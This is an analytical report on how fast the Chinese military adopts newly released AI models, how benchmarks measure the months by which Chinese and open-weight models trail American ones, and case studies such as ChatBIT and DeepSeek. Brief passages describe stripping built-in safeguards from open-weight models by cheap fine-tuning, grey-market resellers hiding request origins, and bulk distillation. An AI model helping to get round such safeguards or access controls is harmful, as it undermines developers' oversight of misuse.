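# How fast rival militaries adopt newly released AI models, and what that does to lead time and the arms race

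## What it takes for a military to use a newly released AI model

Commercial companies make the most capable AI models, so armed forces that want one have to get it from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons through a problem before it answers. By March a hospital of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) had authorised a smaller version of R1 to suggest treatment plans to doctors, according to Daily Excelsior's *China's PLA deploys AI tool 'DeepSeek' in military hospitals, non-combat functions*. The hospital is the general hospital of the Central Theatre Command, one of the PLA's regional commands. Its use of the model was announced about two months after R1's release.

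The Washington think tank FDD (2025) noted that the PLA was using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles while it explored whether they would suit combat. The speed of adoption still matters to defence planners because it bears on whether a country whose companies lead in AI models also gains a military lead, and how long that lead lasts. Answering that question requires distinguishing three things that are easy to confuse: a rival model matching the leader on tests, a rival military buying or adapting such a model, and a rival force using it in operations.

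### Weights, fine-tuning, distillation and hardware

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model responds to any input. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the file private, and customers send requests to the developer's servers through an account. More than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. "Frontier" models are the most capable models of either kind at a given date.

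Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights for a particular job by continuing its training on a smaller set of specialised examples, such as intelligence reports. It requires either access to the weights or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service. In distillation, an engineer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another, usually smaller, model on the answers. The engineer doesn't need the strong model's weights, and the smaller model tends to improve most on the kinds of task the questions covered.

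Running a trained model, which is called inference, requires chips with enough memory to hold its weights. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At two bytes each, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, or two 80-gigabyte chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times as many. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*), whereas the larger version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss runs on one 80-gigabyte chip. A military without a large computing cluster can download Kimi K3 but has no practical way to use it.

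### Four routes to a new capability

Downloading and running an open-weight model requires storage, inference hardware and some engineers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that controls have to act before publication or on the hardware, because nobody can recall the file afterwards and users can get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of computing for one recent Chinese model. The committees also note that users can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside other products, which makes the copies hard to trace. Someone who stole the weights of a proprietary model would be in much the same position as a downloader, and the only barrier would have been the developer's security.

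An account requires only a login, a means of payment and an internet connection. It also gives the provider the most control, since the provider can log requests, refuse them or close the account. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, offers no commercial access in China. Chinese AI companies have got round such limits by using grey-market resellers that hide where requests come from, according to a joint advisory on Chinese distillation by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). For a military, the greater drawback is the risk to secrecy, because every request goes to a foreign company's servers. Reuters reviewed Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, had judged outside models unfit for classified material (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*,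 2026). The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that would run inside military networks.

That workaround, distillation, requires access to the stronger model, a base model to train, and chips to train it on, though far fewer than a frontier model needs. Building a general-purpose rival requires access in bulk. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. China's government rejects such accusations, and Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 this way. Providers can look for abnormal patterns of use, make their answers to suspect accounts less useful for training, and warn one another, but none of these measures affects the new model once it exists.

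Building an equal model independently takes research staff, data and a large cluster of training chips, but no access to the rival's model. Export controls on chips are the main way to hinder this. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that commercial laboratories rather than the state do this work in China, and the PLA then adopts what they make. An American lead in models is therefore first a lead over Chinese companies. How far it is also a lead over the PLA depends on how quickly the PLA can adopt those companies' products.

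A rival can pursue all the routes at once and needs only one to succeed. Commey models each route as having a constant chance per year of delivering an adequate substitute, at rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the average wait is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) years. With invented rates of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 2 and the average wait is six months. Closing the fastest route entirely would lengthen that wait to a year, while closing the slowest would add about three weeks. The routes are not actually independent, since distillation usually depends on accounts, and a provider that polices its accounts well slows both. Nobody has measured the actual rates, and Commey's own figures are illustrative.

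### From release to operational use

After a military gets access to a model, the next step is to adapt it, because a general model's training data includes little of the military's own reports, sensor data and procedures. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry are probably prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence work, having recognised the limits of general ones.

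The military then has to install the model where its data is. Armed forces keep classified material on networks with no internet connection, so a unit must carry the weights in, supply its own hardware and repeat the transfer for each new version. One PLA request for comments named models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax and required all of them to work on an internal network without internet access, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The unit may also have to buy the hardware separately. McFaul and Bresnick found that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which fall under American export controls, for modelling work with a DeepSeek model and one from Alibaba. Drones and vehicles limit the choice of model further, because it has to fit on the small computer they carry.

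How much testing and authorisation a model needs depends heavily on its job. A doctor can ignore poor treatment advice, but a poor suggestion about targets may kill the wrong people. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes PLA institutions that favour DeepSeek but want the military to verify its claimed advantages first. Chinese defence researchers had reported uneven response times, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and samples too small to support firm conclusions. One compact DeepSeek model sometimes proposed over-aggressive target assignments. Any of these findings could delay a combat system for a long time without delaying a hospital assistant.

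Personnel also need to learn what the model does well and when to distrust it, and commanders have to fit it into existing routines. Outsiders probably see this step least. For comparison, Cheung and Lau report that the professional literature on Chinese police forces describes DeepSeek as a tool for predicting threats, but officers mostly use it to draft documents and for other basic tasks.

The total delay depends on how long each step takes and which steps can run in parallel. When steps run in parallel, only the longest adds to the total. Suppose that access takes a day, adaptation two months, installation three, testing four and training one. Done one after another, these steps take about ten months. If engineers adapt the model while others install the servers, and users train during testing, they take about seven. A force that already has servers, a test procedure and trained users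 from an earlier model can move faster, so the delay for a first model doesn't reliably predict the delay for its successor.

### Lag, delay, lead and window

Four intervals describe this sequence. In an invented example, a company in country A releases a model on 1 January, and a company in country B releases an equally capable one on 1 July. Each military can obtain its own country's model on the day of release. Country A's military first uses its model on 1 October, and country B's does so on 1 December.

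| Interval | Starts when | Ends when | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | a developer releases a model | a rival developer releases a model that performs as well | 6 months |
| Fielding delay | a model becomes available to a military | its personnel use it in their work or operations | 9 months for A, 5 for B |
| Fielded lead | one military uses a capability | its rival uses an equal one | 2 months |
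| Adoption window | a developer releases a model | a rival military first uses that model or an equal one | 11 months |

A's six-month lead in models shrank to two months in the field because its forces took longer than B's to field a model. When a rival military downloads the original model, there is no capability lag, so the adoption window is the rival's own fielding delay. The two months the PLA hospital took to adopt R1 are an example, for a task with modest demands.

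Measured adoption time depends on which event counts as the "release". Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the opening of access through accounts, the publication of the weights, and deployment by the actor being studied. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model. Moonshot opened accounts for Kimi K3 at once and published the weights eleven days later, and OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for 264 days. For a military that works only on closed networks, the relevant starting date is the publication of the weights.

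### What public evidence can prove

Armed forces seldom announce when they begin to use a model, so outside analysts infer it from documents. Research papers are the weakest evidence among these. A paper shows that people at a named institution worked with a particular model, often with a detailed account of their method, but not that any unit adopted the result. For instance, AsiaOne reports that a study at China's Academy of Military Sciences put a target-recognition model on tactical hardware, but in simulated maritime operations. Papers are also a poor guide to when the work was done. A 2025 paper from Unit 96941 concerned GPT-3.5, which was released in 2022. That gap may reflect slow adoption, slow publication or a preference for a cheap older model, and the paper alone is not enough to tell which.

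A patent describes a system's design, but the applicant may not have built it. Recorded Future (2025) is therefore cautious in reporting that the PLA has shown clear interest in generative AI for intelligence, has designed methods and systems, and has "likely procured" such tools.

A procurement notice, a public document in which a military unit says what it wants to buy, is better evidence of demand because it comes from a prospective user and is dated. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, uses thousands of them to study the PLA's "priorities and ambitions". Such notices can show little more than that, and a notice does not prove that a supplier delivered anything. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range, a training environment for computer attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent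 penetration". According to IANS, the congressional investigators cite a later notice with the same two phrases but identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The repetition could mean that the idea was spreading, or that the first project had achieved little.

A contract award shows that a military has chosen a supplier and committed to pay it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 different winners. The notices show that the PLA is buying on a large scale, but they don't show whether the products passed their tests, how many people use them, or whether they work well enough to matter.

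Observed use is the strongest evidence, though some observations are stronger than others. The PLA hospital announced an authorisation, and The Independent adds that the hospital stored and processed all data on local servers, but neither fact shows how often doctors consulted the model. A provider can see what its account holders do and may publish what it finds, whereas a downloaded model on a closed network sends no record to anyone. Public evidence of use is therefore likely to overrepresent proprietary models, and a lack of public evidence that armed forces use open-weight models is a poor guide to how much they use them.

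These documents mostly set limits on how long adoption took. A confirmed use sets an upper limit, since an earlier use may have gone unreported. A procurement notice suggests that the unit seeking the system still lacked it on that date, though other units may already have had it. Secret purchases appear in neither record, so adoption may have been faster than the public record shows. An analyst who counts a paper or a notice as first use makes the opposite error, because adoption then looks faster than it was.

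## How many months rival models trail the best American ones

Capability lag is easier to observe than military use of the models, because evaluators can give the same tests to any rival models they can access. American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Most measurements published in 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind.

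### How evaluators turn scores into months

To measure the lag, evaluators need a common scale. A single test soon stops being useful because the best models answer nearly everything on it correctly, so Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. A trailing model's lag is the time from when a leading model first reached its score to the trailing model's own release.

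Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in the data that Epoch AI published that May. It came out five months (153 days) after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5, and more than eight months after GPT-5, which scores slightly below it. A straight line between the two American models' scores, plotted by release date, reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives a lag of nearly seven months.

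All three conventions are in use. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers trend lines fitted to both countries' models, because counting from the next model up or down biases the result in one direction or the other. However, a fitted line hides sudden breaks in the trend. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, counts from the first proprietary model to reach the follower's score on another composite scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By that rule, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best proprietary model scored 60.

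That nine-point difference is a gap in score, which can change separately from the gap in time. When Kimi K2.6 appeared, the best American score on Epoch's index was GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.7, about 6 points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The score gap grew by a quarter, but the lag grew by only three days because it is counted from the date the frontier passed the follower's level, however far the frontier has risen since. The number of months that a point represents also changes. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models that don't reason before they answer. An 8-point gap equals about seven months at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower one.

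### A scale based on odds

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests models for the American government and uses a scale with a more direct meaning. Its method comes from the statistics of school examinations, with models in the place of students and tasks in the place of questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

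p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results, then rescales them so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds, as in chess Elo ratings. A lead of d points multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400).

In CAISI's assessment of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

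Press reports often give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. Such percentages shrink when models approach the top score on a test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% or more on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, within about three points of each other, but were 33 points apart on a set of abstract puzzles. An average over many nearly solved tests can therefore show near-parity between models that differ greatly on hard tasks. It also can't be converted into months without the dates when earlier models reached the same scores.

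### Measurements since October 2025

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The estimate for January to May 2026 was four months, but the method had changed, so the rise doesn't show that the lag grew.

For each day, the newer method finds the best open-weight model available and measures the time since the best frontier model was last not significantly better than it. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled test results, and counts an earlier frontier model as matched if the open-weight model beats it in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models. If they must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. The average also includes waiting time, because a lag of five months on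 the day an open-weight model appears grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it.

These figures cover open-weight models from any country. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open-weight or not, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. The open-weight average is shorter partly because an American company, Meta, made the best open-weight model for a time. Its Llama 3.1-405B matched the best proprietary models until September 2024. Since then the two lags have been about the same because most leading open-weight models have been Chinese.

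CAISI estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Overall, the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own report had placed it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months older than V4 Pro. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the domains equally. The abstract ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, were not public.

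Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months. The assessment lists no test of abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, and GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench against DeepSeek V4 Pro's 44%, well within the margin of error. These results therefore don't show that China has gained two months on the frontier since DeepSeek V4 Pro.

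Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had earlier found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. One part of the evaluation is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed like the best models released four months earlier on these tasks. The other part is a set of simulated attacks on whole networks. In the main one, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier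 on cyber tasks even when it was released.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that then led open-weight models on cyber tasks (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, a figure The Decoder took from the institutes' charts (*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

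Kimi K3 finished the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. However, GPT-5.5, which is nearly three months older than Kimi K3, scored 41% in CAISI's earlier run of ExploitBench, so the lag on this skill was probably at least that long.

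Later results fall in the same range. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on a separate index of cyber ability. In September it had reported a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that asks about photographs of half-assembled furniture. At the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on Chinese companies.

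### Why the figures disagree

The choice of test can change the result for a single model by a factor of two or more.

| Follower | Tests | Performs like | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (February and March 2026) | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, single cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
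| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, network attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | nearly 7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ in large part because developers could see some of the tests but not others. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models trailed proprietary ones by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. The lag is the time between the first proprietary model passing a given score and the first open-weight model passing it, with scores usually set five percentage points apart.

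Public test questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can choose training methods because they raise scores on well-known tests. Either would make a model perform better on those tests than on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index, which relies on public benchmarks, probably understates the lag for this reason.

The gap is also wider on private software tests than on public ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of repairs to real programs, and 16 points behind on the non-public PortBench. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Tuning to public benchmarks may not explain the whole difference, because PortBench involves rewriting programs rather than repairing them. Private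 results can also overstate the lag, because evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower the scores. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled and reproducing one of the developer's published scores.

The length of the task matters too, because errors accumulate. Suppose one model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 99% of the time and another 95% of the time, and neither can recover from a mistake. The first would complete the attack 72% of the time and the second 19%. A small difference on single tasks can become a large one on long operations, which fits the longer lags that AISI found on simulated networks. The institute treats those results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than single tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled because a step was too hard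 or because it lost track of the plan. The Decoder suggests a possible narrower cause for Kimi K3's weakness. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, as the US government alleges, those answers would have included little offensive cyber work because Anthropic blocks it.

Every estimate of the lag also depends on which models count as the frontier. Epoch's index covers only models with enough public test results, and developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's first run. GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, scored 41%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, scored 57%. Counting from public release also leaves out any time the developer spent using a model internally before then.

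Some of the evaluators have a stake in the answer, but the choice of tests explains more of the disagreement than nationality does. DeepSeek and Z.ai gain customers by appearing level with American companies, and China Daily is a state newspaper. CAISI belongs to a government that restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it isn't obvious which result would suit that government better, since a long lag suggests that its policy works and a short one supports calls for stricter measures. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked unflattering ones afterwards, although outsiders can't inspect PortBench. Evaluators elsewhere have obtained similar numbers. The British institute's single tasks gave the same four months for GLM-5.2 on cyber, and the private benchmarks, mostly run by non-governmental groups, gave lags at least as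 long as CAISI's eight months.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. It shrank between 2025 and 2026 in UK AISI's cyber results, but across the seventeen benchmarks it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. All these measurements cover only advances that rivals have already matched, so the averages leave out any that remain unmatched. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

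### Lags on real software

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026), a review, dates when AI systems first found, proved and repaired security flaws in software that people actually use, rather than in the prepared targets used in benchmarks. The researchers collected more than 50,000 sources, had AI agents extract and score the evidence, and checked each of the resulting 128 dated steps themselves. They rated how independently a system works separately from how often it is right. At the most relevant level here, a system completes the task on a given target without human help. They call such a system capable if most of its results are right, and expert if about nine in ten are.

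The first system to find software flaws unaided at the capable level did so around June 2025, and one that anyone could sign up for followed five months later. Open-weight models took about ten months, until April 2026, when the Chrome team confirmed flaws reported by an agent running Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. At the expert level, public systems followed after about nine months and open-weight models after nearly fourteen. Open-weight models trailed by the same amounts in proving that a suspected flaw is real. The evidence on repairs is thinner, and the estimate that open-weight models trail by ten to twelve months rests on benchmarks and inference.

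Each date depends on a few early reports. Without the earliest source at either end, the nine-month delay for public systems at the expert level could be anything from a week to nearly ten months. Lbath and colleagues treat the delays as upper limits, because a model may have been good enough well before anyone documented it at work. They found that open-weight models trailed by about eight months on twelve security benchmarks, with a range of 5.4 to 10. They also cite a CAISI estimate that GLM-5.3 trails by about four months, compared with six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index.

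Some of the extra time passed after the models were released. Kimi K2.5 had been available for nearly three months when Chrome confirmed its findings. The expert-level result, from October 2026, used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been available since April. In those months, somebody had to build software to direct the model through a large body of code, run it, and have the results checked. A military that downloads the same weights has to do comparable work before it can use them.

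## Open-weight models in the Chinese military: Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen

ChatBIT, a question-answering system for military intelligence, is the best-known case of Chinese military researchers adapting a foreign open-weight model. They built it from the American company Meta's Llama models and published their paper in June 2024, about sixteen months after Llama's release. DeepSeek's models spread much faster. Procurement documents from the PLA and China's defence industry mentioned them by February 2025, within six weeks of R1's release on 20 January, and a PLA hospital had authorised a version of R1 by 23 March. No public document shows a combat unit using ChatBIT or DeepSeek in operations.

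### ChatBIT

Six researchers built ChatBIT: three from the Beijing Institute of Technology, one from Minzu University, and two from institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, the analysis of news, web pages and other published material. They considered existing language models too prone to inventing facts for this work, so they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue they had collected from the internet.

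The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of the same Llama model, on questions about military matters. They scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, two older families of measures that compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer. In its basic form, ROUGE-n is

ROUGE-n = (n-word sequences that the answer shares with the reference) / (n-word sequences in the reference).

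ROUGE-L instead uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. BLEU measures how much of the model's answer occurs in the reference and penalizes answers that are too short. ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 2.4 points on BLEU, 3.2 on ROUGE-1, 2.3 on ROUGE-2 and 1.6 on ROUGE-L. These are small gains on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

These scores are also a poor measure of accuracy. A twenty-word answer that gets a missile's range wrong can share nineteen words with the reference answer, which gives it a ROUGE-1 score of 95%. Fine-tuning on military dialogue would tend to raise such scores just by teaching the model to phrase its answers like military texts. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes two examples from the paper that are more informative, although the ChatBIT researchers chose both themselves. When asked about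 the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work correctly and Vicuna did not. ChatBIT also answered a question about a Chinese method of rating weapons in depth, while Vicuna's answer was superficial.

Reports that ChatBIT performs about 90% as well as GPT-4 appear to be based on a misunderstanding. Cheung gives that figure for Vicuna, and a model can beat Vicuna on the wording of military answers without coming close to GPT-4 on anything else.

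*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), the Reuters article that made ChatBIT widely known, quotes Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta. She doubted that the researchers could have achieved much with 100,000 records when most models learn from trillions of tokens. The comparison is only partly fair, because ChatBIT was built on Llama, which had already learned from about a trillion tokens, and fine-tuning normally needs far less data than the original training. Still, a small set of examples mostly teaches a model the vocabulary and form of the answers, and does much less to improve its reasoning.

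The interval is sixteen months if the researchers used the first Llama, which Meta released in February 2023, and eleven months if they used Llama 2, which followed in July. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but give the first Llama's release date. The paper's abstract refers to LLaMA-13B, the spelling Meta used for the first generation. Either interval includes the time the researchers took to write and publish the paper, so they may have had a working system much earlier.

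Zhang and colleagues hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether the PLA had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. China's defence ministry did not reply to questions. The evidence on ChatBIT is therefore a research paper describing a prototype.

### Meta's licence

Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for military purposes, warfare, nuclear applications, espionage or weapons development. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

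Meta could do little beyond saying so, because it had already published the weights. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model*, Meta also argued that one "outdated version" of Llama hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. The argument was self-serving, since Meta was defending its policy of publishing weights, but events soon supported it.

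In November 2024, the month of the Reuters article, Meta changed its policy to let American government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence, according to RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025). Until then, the ban had probably restrained American agencies more than the PLA, because those agencies and their contractors generally have to follow software licences.

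### Chinese base models before R1

Other Chinese defence organisations experimented with Llama 2 in 2024. Cheung describes a study by researchers at AVIC, the state aircraft manufacturer, on jamming enemy radar in air combat. Llama 2 chose the jammer's general settings, and a smaller program trained by trial and error made the rapid adjustments. In simulation, using both raised the smaller program's reward, the score it was trained to maximise, by 25% to 31%. The researchers defined that score themselves, and it doesn't show how many more aircraft would survive. Researchers at the state arms company Norinco explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises.

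These projects used old models even though newer ones were freely available. The jamming paper appeared in October 2024, when Llama 2 was fifteen months old and Meta had released Llama 3.1. The same month, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) filed a patent application for processing satellite images with the smallest version of Llama 2. The researchers may have started their projects long before publishing, or found that a small old model was good enough and cheap to run.

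By then some defence organisations were already working with Chinese models. Recorded Future traced the change in the products of DataExa, whose customers include PLA commands. In October 2023 DataExa described a development platform for its military model that included Llama, the international research model BLOOM, and ChatGLM, which comes from Tsinghua University and Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai). A video from the following month showed the company's intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, and in September 2024 DataExa applied for a patent on a method that started from Alibaba's Qwen.

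In October 2024, a Norinco institute applied for a patent on an intelligence model built from ChatGLM. It proposed to train the model on reports from spies, intercepted signals and satellite images as well as public sources. *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a GLM model fine-tuned to pick out names, relationships and events. Most of the team worked at an institute of a state missile manufacturer. Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's two authors from the Academy of Military Science, was also an inventor on a December 2024 patent application for writing Chinese news briefs from English websites. The application mentions Qwen and ChatGLM alongside Llama. The move to domestic models had thus begun before DeepSeek released R1, which sped it up.

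### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek appeared in publicly displayed military equipment almost immediately after its release. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks without a driver at 50 kilometres an hour. According to The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military*, Landship, a Chongqing company that makes self-driving software, said it had installed DeepSeek in the vehicle, which was on show at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Such a vehicle takes longer than a month to design, so Landship presumably added the model to an existing one. Language models are poorly suited to steering at speed, so DeepSeek probably interprets instructions or helps with planning while other software drives.

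The first reports of daily use described non-combat tasks. The PLA general hospital in Beijing built DeepSeek into its electronic patient records, and the hospital of the Central Theatre Command and units of the People's Armed Police also used DeepSeek's models. FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) reports that the defence mobilisation office in Nanjing published a manual on planning evacuations with DeepSeek. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggested that hospitals and training programmes gave the PLA a controlled setting in which to solve technical problems before trying riskier uses.

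The Central Theatre Command hospital runs "R1-70B", which appears to be based on an American model. The only 70-billion-parameter version of R1 in DeepSeek's release notes is Meta's Llama 3.3, which DeepSeek trained further on R1's answers. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024. If the hospital uses this version, a PLA institution was running a modified Llama model less than four months after Meta released the original, probably without deliberately choosing an American model.

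Suppliers also moved quickly. TRS, a Beijing software company that sells intelligence tools to the PLA, switched its main model to one of DeepSeek's in April 2024, according to its annual report. The company names NUDT and the PLA's National Defense University among the customers for the version that analyses open sources. On 11 March 2025, seven weeks after R1's release, TRS announced that it had added R1 and used it to develop a model for simulating crises and wars. Recorded Future warns that companies like TRS have an incentive to exaggerate. Still, a supplier with a finished product can swap one model for another in weeks, faster than a military unit could build a system from nothing.

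### What PLA units asked for

Most of the procurement documents that mentioned DeepSeek in the first half of 2025 date from March, April and May. By late May, Recorded Future had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek, far more than to Qwen or ChatGLM, but one document could contain several references. In December 2025, Republican committee chairmen asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek* (2025) supported the request by quoting an American official who had cited "more than 150 procurement records". If that figure came from Recorded Future's count, it overstated the number of documents.

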